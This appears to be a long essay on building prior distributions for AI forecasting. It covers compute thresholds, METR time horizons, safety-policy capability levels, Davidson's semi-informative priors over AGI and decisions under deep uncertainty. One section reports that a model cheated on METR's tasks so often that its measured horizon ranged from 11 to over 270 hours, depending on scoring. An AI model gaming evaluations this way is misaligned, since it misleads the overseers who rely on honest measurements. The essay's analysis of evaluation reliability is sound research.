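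The five percentage points above 100% stand for no real coding work, but they determine where the threshold lies. The share of coding work that AI automates is 1.05/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is ability measured from the curve's midpoint in units scaled to its steepness. This share reaches 100% at z = 3. If the curve levelled off at 101%, it would reach 100% at z = 4.6, and if it levelled off at exactly 100%, it would never get there. The three curves are hard to tell apart while AI automates only part of the work. The AI Futures Project chose a ceiling above 100% because, it argues, it would be unrealistic for people always to remain better at some important coding tasks.

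The second new anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing capacity the company uses to serve customers.

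Each forecaster weights the three anchors, giving uplift the most weight, and the model mixes the results. The anchors give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the inputs for each anchor. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing, but they admit they may have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift parameters.

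Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, adjusts the model's results to account for factors it may omit. With his settings, the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowers to 60% and 80%. Since August, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

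### Measurements near the top of the scale

A prior over a required time horizon is useful only if testers can tell how close models are to that horizon, and METR's suite has few tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", but only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are that long. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Like a perfect score, a lower bound puts no upper limit on estimates of a model's ability.

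Measurements were imprecise even below that level. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans 3.5 doublings, or 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent estimates by up to 20%, or only a third of a doubling.

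How testers score cheating can matter far more. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. R&D World reports the three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

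The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings or 18 months of progress. The middle figure has a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, leaving out the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

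The two figures measure different things, so more runs of the same tasks wouldn't settle which to use. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed the task honestly. This may understate its ability, because a model that cheated might also have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. An employer who wants usable code would prefer the first rule. Someone worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions might care about the cheating itself, which neither rule measures.

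A forecaster with a required horizon can't tell from the middle result whether the model has passed it. The interval runs from less than two working days to 5.7 working years, which includes Kokotajlo's one-year requirement. (His requirement is for 80% success, which is harder.) The measurement would hardly change a prior spread over that range. Ordinary observation does help, since companies that could use the model still employed programmers.

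Very long horizons also lack a settled meaning. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do so with no feedback at all. The January note for METR raises this question, but METR has no tasks that involve repeated contact with a person, so its data can't show which is right. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Those for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A requirement of "one year" is therefore incomplete until the forecaster specifies the kind of task, the success rate, the amount of feedback and the treatment of cheating.

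### Thresholds in safety policies

AI developers also set capability thresholds in their safety policies, usually in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for cyber abilities. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model can qualify as "Critical" by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

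In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached the High capability threshold, a step the model's system card describes as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level.

The February and September decisions used different standards of proof. A company can treat a model as High as a precaution while thinking that it probably isn't. The seven months from one mark to the next therefore reflect changes in testing and in how cautious the company was, as well as growth in ability.

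"Cannot rule out" does not specify a probability. The statement is true whether the chance that a model is Critical is 2% or 60%, and a proper prior that covers high levels of ability rarely makes that chance zero. To act on such a statement, a developer has to decide what chance is high enough to justify the precautions.

The threshold is a judgement, since nobody has fixed how many systems count as "many" or how good their defences must be. We can still model it with a probability distribution. Suppose a developer's best estimate puts a model one unit of ability below the threshold, the estimate has a standard error of one unit, and reasonable readings of the definition also vary with a standard deviation of one unit. If both are bell curves, the chance that the model is over the threshold is 24%. Perfect testing would remove the uncertainty about the model's ability, but would lower the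 chance only to 16%. To lower it further, the developer would have to make the definition more precise.

A prior over a threshold like "Critical" could be about at least two events. The first is that OpenAI calls a model Critical by some date. This is easy to check afterwards, but it depends on the company's incentives and on whether it rewrites its policy. The second is that a model with stated tools and budget breaks into, say, three of ten named test systems without help. This event is more directly related to the danger, and outsiders could check it if they had access to the model. A planner deciding on security measures should use the second, while an investor guessing when OpenAI will restrict a product may prefer the first.

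Loose wording can also change forecasts of milestones that nobody has tied to a policy. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for machines being able to automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart. The gap probably reflects how people respond to the wording more than what they believe about AI.

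Real differences in definition matter too. The milestone in *AI 2027* was a "superhuman coder", which had to match a company's programmers if each were 30 times faster and had 30 copies. An automated coder only has to replace the programmers as they are. Someone who compares the group's forecasts from 2025 and 2026 without noticing this change would misjudge how far they moved.

A forecaster should report a separate probability for each definition of a milestone instead of averaging them, unless she cares which verdict a future judge will reach. Suppose she gives a 70% chance that the milestone arrives by 2030 on a loose definition and a 30% chance on a strict one. The average, 50%, is the probability that a judge who is equally likely to use either definition will say the milestone arrived by 2030. It is not the probability of either event she forecast.

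## Applying the method to years and research effort

The priors over compute and time horizons relied on an estimate of what a milestone requires. A forecaster without such an estimate can still count how long people have tried and failed to reach it. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

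Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched the field of AI. Each year they learn only how much time, labour and computation people have put into AI research, and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson asks what probability, at the end of 2020, they should have given to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success p, and gave p a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The chance of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

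With AGI, every trial so far has failed. If each year counts as a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the rule gives 2021 a chance of 1/66 and each later year a slightly smaller one. The chance of 16 more failures is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because of what the same prior implies about 1956. The mean of a uniform prior is one half, so the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Anyone at the time could have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The rule leaves that knowledge out, so only failures lower its forecasts, and they are still too high after 64 years of failure. The results also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success within the first ten years is 83% if a trial lasts two years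 and 99% if it lasts a month.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps the repeated trials but lets the forecaster set four inputs. The first-trial probability f is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures lower that chance. The start date is when failures begin to count as evidence. The last input is the definition of a trial, such as a calendar year or a given increase in research effort. Together, f and v pick out a beta prior of the kind that evaluators use for repeated tests. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

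1/(1/f + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where f is 1/2 and v is 1.

If f is 1/100, 50 failures lower the chance of success on the next trial to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson finds 1/600 much too low, because 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1 in 100. With v at 10, even 100 failures lower the chance only to 1/110, which he considers too small a change. He prefers values of v from 0.5 to 1.

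With one virtual success, the prior has the same effect as 1/f − 1 imaginary failures. After n real ones, the next trial fails with probability (1/f − 1 + n)/(1/f + n). When we multiply such fractions over k trials, each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves

chance of success within k trials = k/(1/f − 1 + n + k)

Davidson's central value for f, the chance of success in the first year, is 1/300. With n = 64 years without AGI and k = 16 more years to come, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

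We can update this forecast to the end of 2026, assuming nobody has built AGI as Davidson defines it by then. With n = 70 and k = 10, the chance is 10/379, or 2.6%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule. The denominator is unchanged because six years have moved from k to n. The forecast is lower because fewer years remain before 2036. The chance for the next single year has fallen only slightly, from 1/364 to 1/370.

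### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson considers f both the most important input and the hardest to pin down. He estimates it from comparable cases:

- He lists 11 successful scientific and technological efforts, which took a median of 75 years. Such a list leaves out the failures, so his cautious estimate is a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which gives f = 1/300.
- Mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year.
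- If only two past developments changed work and society as much as AGI would, f should be below about 1/130.
- Researchers in 2020 were pursuing perhaps ten transformative technologies. If f were above about 1/100 for each, the method would predict implausibly many successes.

He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The table shows how much the choice matters, assuming a start date of 1956 and one virtual success.

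| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 100 years | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

(A summary of the model, Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. His figure is 1/300, and 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. Anyone who put 4% into the formula as f would get 15%.)

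In this model, researchers' long failure to build AGI does little to show that AGI can't be close, though people sometimes argue that it does. Someone who starts with f at 1/1000 has moved only to 1/1064 after 64 failures, so nearly all of their doubt comes from what they expected in 1956. The failures change an optimist's estimate much more, because they contradict the optimist's early confidence.

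The start date has a fairly small effect if early years are given less weight than modern ones. With f at 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, lowers it to 0.2%, but this counts a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson instead weights each year by the pace of technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1%.

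### An infinite expected wait

With f at 1/300, Davidson's prior gives a 299/(299 + k) chance of no AGI in the first k years. This chance approaches zero as k grows, so the probabilities of all possible years add up to 1, which makes the prior proper. The median wait is 299 years.

The average wait, however, is infinite. To find it, we add up the chances of still waiting after 0 years, 1 year, 2 years and so on:

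299/299 + 299/300 + 299/301 + …

The sum grows without limit because its terms shrink too slowly, as in the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, but the growth is gradual. If we count every wait of more than a million years as exactly a million, the average is about 2,400 years, and each tenfold increase in the cutoff adds about 690 years.

The average wait for AGI is infinite for any v up to 1, which includes all of Davidson's preferred values. With v at 2, it would be 599 years. Yet raising v from 1 to 2 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.7%, so what happens over the next 16 years will provide almost no evidence about which value is right. As with the halving prior over compute, the infinite average is a problem only for decisions whose stakes grow with the quantity being estimated, which here is the length of the wait.

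The prior is also equivalent to Gott's rule with 299 years added to the time already elapsed. Gott's rule gives something an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. After n failed years, the prior gives a chance of (299 + n)/(299 + n + k) that the next k years will fail too. The extra 299 years represent background knowledge that Gott's rule leaves out, that projects like this usually take a long time. They also make the prior proper from the start, unlike the weighting behind Gott's rule.

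### Counting research effort instead of years

Calendar years take no account of how many people are working on the problem. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have put into AI. He bases this on a standard economic model, in which the level of technology A grows according to

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether earlier progress makes further progress easier or harder, and the evidence suggests that it is below 1. If R is the total number of researcher-years so far, solving the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), so each 1% increase in R raises A by a fixed percentage. If each 1% increase in the level of technology, A, is equally likely to bring AGI, then so is each 1% increase in R. That assumption about technology is a judgement, but the approach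 follows the earlier advice to use a scale on which known mechanisms act evenly.

Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that the new definition gives the same forecasts as calendar years when research effort grows at its normal rate. He takes that rate to be about 4.3% a year, the average growth in total US research effort between 1930 and 2014. Based mainly on the growth in published papers, he estimates that the number of AI researchers grows by about 11% a year. A year of 11% growth contains as many 1% steps as about two and a half years of 4.3% growth, so we can replace n = 64 and k = 16 in the formula with n = 160 and k = 40. This gives 40/499, or 8%. At the end of 2026, with the same growth, the formula gives 5%.

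His third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to train a system. The table gives his results for AGI by 2036 as seen from the end of 2020.

| What counts as a trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f and late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

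The central figure for compute is an average of four approaches. The first converts the estimate for research effort, assuming that doubling total effort is equivalent to five doublings of compute, and gives 11%. The second and third choose f so that AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time compute reaches the amount used in one human lifetime or in evolution, which gives 12% and about 18% respectively. The fourth uses a log-uniform prior from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP, with 20% of the probability above that range, and gives 22%. The last three depend on biological estimates like Cotra's, and Davidson acknowledges that they depart from the spirit of his report.

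Davidson's family of priors doesn't include the log-uniform prior, because the family can't express confidence in an upper limit. Suppose someone is sure that AGI needs more than 10^20 FLOP and 90% sure that it needs less than 10^40. If each order of magnitude counts as a trial and the prior uses one virtual success, its tail is so long that leaving only 10% of the probability above 10^40 means putting more than 50% on the first three orders of magnitude above 10^20. Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior for anyone who has an upper limit they trust.

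Compute has grown faster than he assumed in his more cautious scenario, where the largest run of 2036 would cost $100 million and use 3.3 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 had covered 3.2 of those orders of magnitude by 2025. On this definition, most of the trials he expected by 2036 have already happened and failed. In his other scenario, the largest run reaches about 10^30 FLOP in 2036. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance that this growth in compute would produce AGI was 29% when he calculated it, and is 17% now that runs up to 5 × 10^26 FLOP have failed to do so.

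### Combining the estimates

Davidson combines the three definitions of a trial. His central estimate starts with a 30% weight on each and 10% on AGI being impossible, then updates these weights on the failure to build AGI by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. The inputs he considers reasonable give chances ranging from 1%, at the cautious end, to 18%. According to Epoch AI, the central estimate also implies a chance of about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

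The weights have to change as failures accumulate. Suppose you give equal weight to the hypothesis that a button makes a noise on half of all presses and the hypothesis that it never makes one. The chance that it ever makes a noise can't be more than 50%. But if you kept the weights equal after each silent press, you would give every new press a 25% chance of making a noise, which implies a 58% chance of a noise within three presses.

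A very optimistic prior can give a low forecast. If the initial chance that AGI is impossible is 20% and f is 1/300, failures up to 2020 raise that chance only to 23%. If f is 1/10, they raise it to 67%, because failure is stronger evidence of impossibility when early success was expected. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% for f at 1/50.

### Does the first trial have a probability?

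One can object that the first trial has no sensible probability, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957 and no trial length is more natural than another. Defining trials as percentage increases in research effort adds another problem, since the first increase from zero is infinitely large.

The length of a trial does not matter if the forecaster adjusts f to match. If trials last a month, she can replace the 299 imaginary failures with 12 × 299. Every term in the formula is then 12 times as large, so the chance over any whole number of years stays the same. Davidson uses very small steps in his calculations and says a fully continuous version would give the same results. For compute, he avoids starting from zero by assuming that one dollar's worth in 1956 could not have produced AGI. Starting from 100 dollars' worth would raise the answer by about two percentage points.

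Because success was unlikely in the early years, Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, so that the yearly chance starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. With the chance of AGI in the first 100 years held at about 25%, the chance by 2036 is 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred, compared with 4.2% for one. The figures are close because these models don't specify how many achievements remain. If a forecaster knew that three independent ones remained and applied Laplace's rule to each, she would get 20% for each and 0.8% for all three.

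His most general reply drops the trials altogether. In an appendix to the Open Philanthropy report, he says that we can take the distribution over the total input that AGI requires as basic. With one virtual success and f at 1/300, the probability that AGI first arrives in year n is

299/((298 + n)(299 + n))

This is a beta-geometric distribution, the distribution of the wait for a first success when the chance per trial has a beta prior. A forecaster can use it directly as her opinion about the wait, without believing that history consists of identical trials. The input f then means only that she gives AGI an even chance of taking more than 299 years. This follows the practical rule of restating a prior as probabilities of observable outcomes.

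The reply answers the objection but removes the reason for choosing this particular shape of prior, and Davidson concedes that the choice is then "unmotivated". He defends it by arguing that other reasonable shapes would change the answer for 2036 by less than a factor of two. With f at 1/100, he gives 8.9% for his own prior, 15% if failures never lower the yearly chance, and 16% for a prior that is flat over the years. But the 16% is the flat prior's chance for 2021 to 2036 calculated from 1956. If that prior covers 100 years and we rule out the 64 that have passed, the chance is 16/36, or 44%. Davidson would exclude that prior because nobody in 1956 had grounds for a firm limit of 100 years, so the factor of two holds only for forecasters who know of no such limit.

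### The academic reviews

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Joe Halpern, and Robin Hanson reviewed Davidson's work before publication. Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, opens by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with those that scatter them throughout. The contrast is relevant here because the results depend heavily on f, which is based on a few loosely defined groups of cases. Reviewers suggested others, including very old ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold. Davidson did not work out their effect, but adding projects that have failed for centuries would presumably lower f.

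One reviewer objects to using a single probability distribution because it can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is unknown, since both get a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But a prior over the bias does distinguish them, because only the unknown coin's forecast should change after a run of tails, and v determines by how much. The objection is stronger when applied to the choice of f. Davidson has no good way of deciding between 1/1000 and 1/100, so his range of 1% to 18% is more informative than the single figure of 8%, which hides this uncertainty.

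### What the model leaves out

The model deliberately uses no information about what AI systems have achieved. The person in isolation doesn't know whether the year's best system can play chess or write software, or how much work remains. The method is also insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI, because the comparisons behind f are too rough to reflect them. In 2021 Davidson thought his near-term forecasts were too high, since the systems of the time were far from AGI. To correct for this, he suggested assuming in advance that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. That assumption was correct if nobody has yet built AGI.

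Forecasts from 2026 that do take AI's achievements into account give far higher probabilities. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, and METR's simple model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. Neither milestone is AGI in Davidson's sense, since a system could automate both kinds of work and still be worse than people at other tasks. The gap still seems much too wide for the different definitions alone to explain.

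Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to close such a gap. To move from 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster must think that the evidence Davidson left out is about 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. If she starts from the 0.9% that calendar years and f = 1/1000 give for the end of 2026, the ratio must be about 107. In 2020, models could do little beyond a minute's work, and models now complete tasks of several hours. That progress might justify the smaller ratio. It is harder to say whether it justifies the larger one, because that depends on how often a field makes such progress and then stalls.

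## Checking the prior and using it in a decision

A forecaster who has built a prior over compute, task lengths or years still has to find out which of her choices the results depend on. Five checks help with this, and their order matters because the later ones are meaningless if the prior or posterior isn't a valid distribution.

1. Confirm that the prior and the posterior both have finite totals. If either total is infinite, the figures a program prints depend on where it stopped or on a limit nobody chose.
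2. Move each limit by several orders of magnitude. If the answer keeps moving with the limit, it reflects the limit more than any knowledge of the quantity.
3. Change the description of the quantity, for example from T to log T. If the same prior now gives the same event a different probability, there is a mistake in the conversion. If a new prior that is flat in the new description changes the decision, the decision depends on the choice of shape.
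4. Simulate the outcomes that the prior predicts. If informed people would have ruled many of them out, the prior is missing something those people know.
5. Report medians and ranges before means. If the mean lies near the edge of the range, a few extreme values determine it.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, describes a version of the second check. Suppose a planner writing a building code ignores earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, and so bans building within 100 metres of a fault. She then repeats the analysis with the cutoff at one in 1,000 years, one in 10,000 and so on. If the distance settles, she can stop. If it goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 without ever settling, there is no best distance, which Nordhaus calls strong tail dominance.

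For example, the simulation can draw many values of T from a log-uniform prior between 10^27 and 10^36 FLOP and record when the largest training run, growing fivefold a year, passes each one. It passes half of them within about six and a half years and all of them within 13. A forecaster who thinks the wait could be longer has to change an assumption. She might add a probability of "never". She might also drop the assumption of steady growth, since at the price assumed earlier the world's whole annual output would buy only about 10^32 FLOP. Davidson did a similar check when he rejected Laplace's rule because of what it would have predicted in 1956.

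### Means and medians

The mean of a log-uniform prior from a to b is (b − a)/ln(b/a). The table shows what happens when a forecaster whose range starts at 10^26 FLOP raises the upper limit tenfold.

| Upper limit (FLOP) | Median | Middle 80% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 10^31 | 10^27 to 10^35 | 4.3 × 10^34 |
| 10^37 | 10^31.5 | 10^27.1 to 10^35.9 | 3.9 × 10^35 |

Raising the upper limit tenfold, from 10^36 to 10^37, roughly triples the median but increases the mean about ninefold. With the upper limit at 10^36, the top order of magnitude holds 10% of the probability but contributes 90% of the mean. The mean is in effect the upper limit divided by 23, and T has an 86% chance of being below the mean. Someone who reports only the mean is mostly reporting the upper limit she chose. The median also depends on that limit, so she should state the limit next to it.

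### A decision about the next run

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP without producing a dangerous capability, and now plans a run ten times larger. If the run reaches T, the developer suffers a fixed loss unless it has already taken a precaution that prevents the loss entirely. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of reaching T is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the loss. With a log-uniform prior up to 10^U FLOP, that chance is 1/(U − 27).

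| Upper limit (FLOP) | Chance that the run reaches T | Precaution costing 1% of the loss | Precaution costing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 11% | Take it | Take it |
| 10^41 | 7% | Take it | Take it |
| 10^56 | 3% | Take it | Skip it |

The developer can buy the cheap precaution without settling the upper limit, since that precaution is worth its cost for any limit below 10^127. The decision on the expensive one changes at a limit of 10^47. Assigning a 20% chance to "never" lowers the three probabilities to 8.9%, 5.7% and 2.8% but changes none of the choices.

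The assumption that the precaution works completely matters more. If it prevents only half the loss, the expensive precaution is worth taking only with the limit of 10^36. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 20% chance of an event tells a decision-maker little about whether a given action would change that chance. It adds that people who accept identical forecasts can still choose differently because their aims and tolerance for risk differ. A company that the loss would bankrupt might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

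### Keeping several priors at once

If the developer can't choose between the three limits, she could average the results. Equal weights give a 7.2% chance, which favours taking the expensive precaution. She should skip it only if her weight on the 10^56 limit exceeds a threshold, which lies between 58% and 80% depending on how she divides the remaining weight between the other two limits.

If she feels that even rough weights would be made up, she can keep all three priors as a set, which philosophers call imprecise probability. Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, opposes this approach but quotes defenders such as Isaac Levi, who thought that evidence is sometimes too thin to justify any exact figure. When new evidence arrives, she updates each prior separately. Under the standard rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, every prior that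 gave the evidence a probability above zero stays in the set, however badly it predicted the evidence. Averaging would have reduced the weight of the priors that predicted it badly.

She also needs a new way to decide, because each option now has several expected values. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* discusses a rule called maximality. Under this rule, she prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every prior in the set, and she may choose any option to which she prefers no other. She must therefore take the cheap precaution, but she may take or skip the expensive one.

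A larger set of priors can give her almost no guidance. If it contains every upper limit from 10^36 upwards, the chance that the next run reaches T can be anything from 11% down to nearly zero, and the rule permits her to skip any precaution that has a drawback. More failed runs widen this range. After failures up to 10^34 FLOP, the chance for the next tenfold larger run can be anything from 50% down to nearly zero. She therefore has to cap the upper limits in the set, just as she had to cap the range of a single prior.

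Elga objects that people with imprecise probabilities can make unreasonable sequences of choices. Suppose the developer pays for the expensive precaution in two parts, 1% of the loss now and 4% just before the run. After paying the 1%, she may stop, because with the limit of 10^56 the remaining 4% costs more than it saves. Under every prior in her set, she would then have done better never to start, because the 1% bought her nothing. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) replies that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that reasonable sequences are possible without them. One way to get them is to choose between whole plans at the start. Maximality then rules out paying the 1% and then stopping, but the developer must stick to her plan when the second payment is due.

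The choice of rule also matters when there are more than two options. Suppose a half-measure costs 2.6% of the loss and prevents half of it. Skipping all precautions beats it only with the limit of 10^56, and the full 5% precaution beats it only with the other two limits. Maximality permits the half-measure because neither alternative beats it under all three limits. Levi's rule excludes it because it permits only options that are best under at least one prior, and the half-measure is never best. Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities, compares Levi's rule with a more permissive one and concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

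### Using only the part of the prior one can defend

Engineers who assess safety-critical software often have to give a definite answer. Some use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the features of the prior that she can defend, then finds the one that gives the worst result among all priors with those features.

Suppose X is the probability that a self-driving car has a fatal failure in any given mile, and the assessor wants to know whether X is at most p. From the way engineers built the car, she can defend a probability θ that X is at most ε, a stricter target than p. She claims nothing else about X. The car then drives n miles without a fatal failure, which has probability (1 − X)^n if the miles are independent. The worst prior puts the whole of θ at exactly ε, because within the strict target that value makes the clean record least likely. It puts the rest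 just above p, because among the unacceptable values that one makes the record most likely. Her posterior confidence that X is at most p is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For example, let p be one fatal failure in 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, and let ε be one in a billion. The table shows how many failure-free miles the assessor needs for 95% confidence.

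| Prior confidence in the strict target | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 570 million |
| 50% | 330 million |
| 90% | 83 million |

The rule of three requires 300 million miles of driving. The conservative method requires fewer only if the assessor starts out more than about 56% confident that the car meets the strict target, so most of the reduction comes from evidence about how engineers built the car.

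After a single failure, the worst prior moves θ to the lowest value of X that the assessor allows, because a car with X close to zero would almost never have failed. If she allows zero, her guaranteed confidence is zero however far the car drives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that nobody should expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, and this gives her a reason to set the lower limit above zero. With 90% prior confidence and one failure, she needs about 540 million miles if the limit is one failure in 10 billion miles, and about a billion miles if it is one in a trillion. Nobody could measure either limit directly. The paper also covers assessors who doubt that successive miles are independent tests, as they might if most of the miles came from the same easy road.

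The developer could apply the method to T. Suppose she has reached 10^27 FLOP and can defend only the claim that T has a 30% chance of being below 10^30. The worst prior puts the whole 30% on T being within the next tenfold increase in compute. If she can also defend the claim that T is no more likely to be in that range than in either of the next two orders of magnitude, the worst case falls to 10%. She therefore has a reason to look for more claims she can defend, and can use the method to measure how much each one lowers the worst case.

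She has to repeat the search for each question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to autonomous vehicles, warns that no single prior is the worst for every purpose and that using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic. For example, the prior that is worst for the next run puts the whole 30% between 10^27 and 10^28, so it assigns zero probability to T being between 10^28 and 10^29. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst case for another question, the probability that software will run without failure in future.

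*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) ties the method to policies that release vehicles in stages, so that safe operation at one stage supports a stronger guarantee for the next. This works because a safe mile is evidence that similar miles will be safe. A training run that stays below T gives much weaker reassurance about a larger run, because the larger run goes beyond everything the developer has tested.

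### Weitzman's dismal theorem

So far we have assumed that the developer knows how large the loss would be. If the scale of a possible disaster is unknown, the expected loss can be infinite even though the distribution of outcomes is proper. This follows from the dismal theorem, which the economist Martin Weitzman proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

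Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's. Suppose log C follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation s, which measures the scale of the uncertainty. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less, and Weitzman sets its value (the marginal utility) at C^−η, where η measures aversion to risk and is often about 2. If s is known, the expected value of an extra unit is

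e^(η²s²/2)

which is finite for every s. In practice, people have to estimate s from n observations. Weitzman uses a prior proportional to 1/s^k, which doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. This prior is improper, but the observations make the posterior proper. For large s, the posterior falls like 1/s^(n+k).

To get the overall expected value, we average the formula over s. The formula grows exponentially in s², but the posterior falls only as a power of s. If η is 2 and n + k is 20, the product of the two is about 0.003 at s = 2, 72 at s = 4 and 54 million at s = 5, and it keeps growing. The average is therefore infinite for any finite number of observations. A proper prior that falls as a power of s has the same effect, so the problem isn't caused by using an improper prior.

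Taken literally, the result means that people should give up almost everything they have to improve the future slightly. Weitzman doesn't recommend this, and instead puts a floor under consumption. He derives the floor from λ, which measures how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of catastrophe. With η = 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is qλ/(1 + qλ). For a 0.5% chance, he takes λ = 1,000 and gets 83%. With λ = 100, which roughly matches estimates for an individual life, the formula gives 33%, and with λ = 10,000 it gives 98%. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends heavily on λ, and Weitzman admits that we are very unsure of its value when the catastrophe is the end of civilisation.

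### Replies to the theorem

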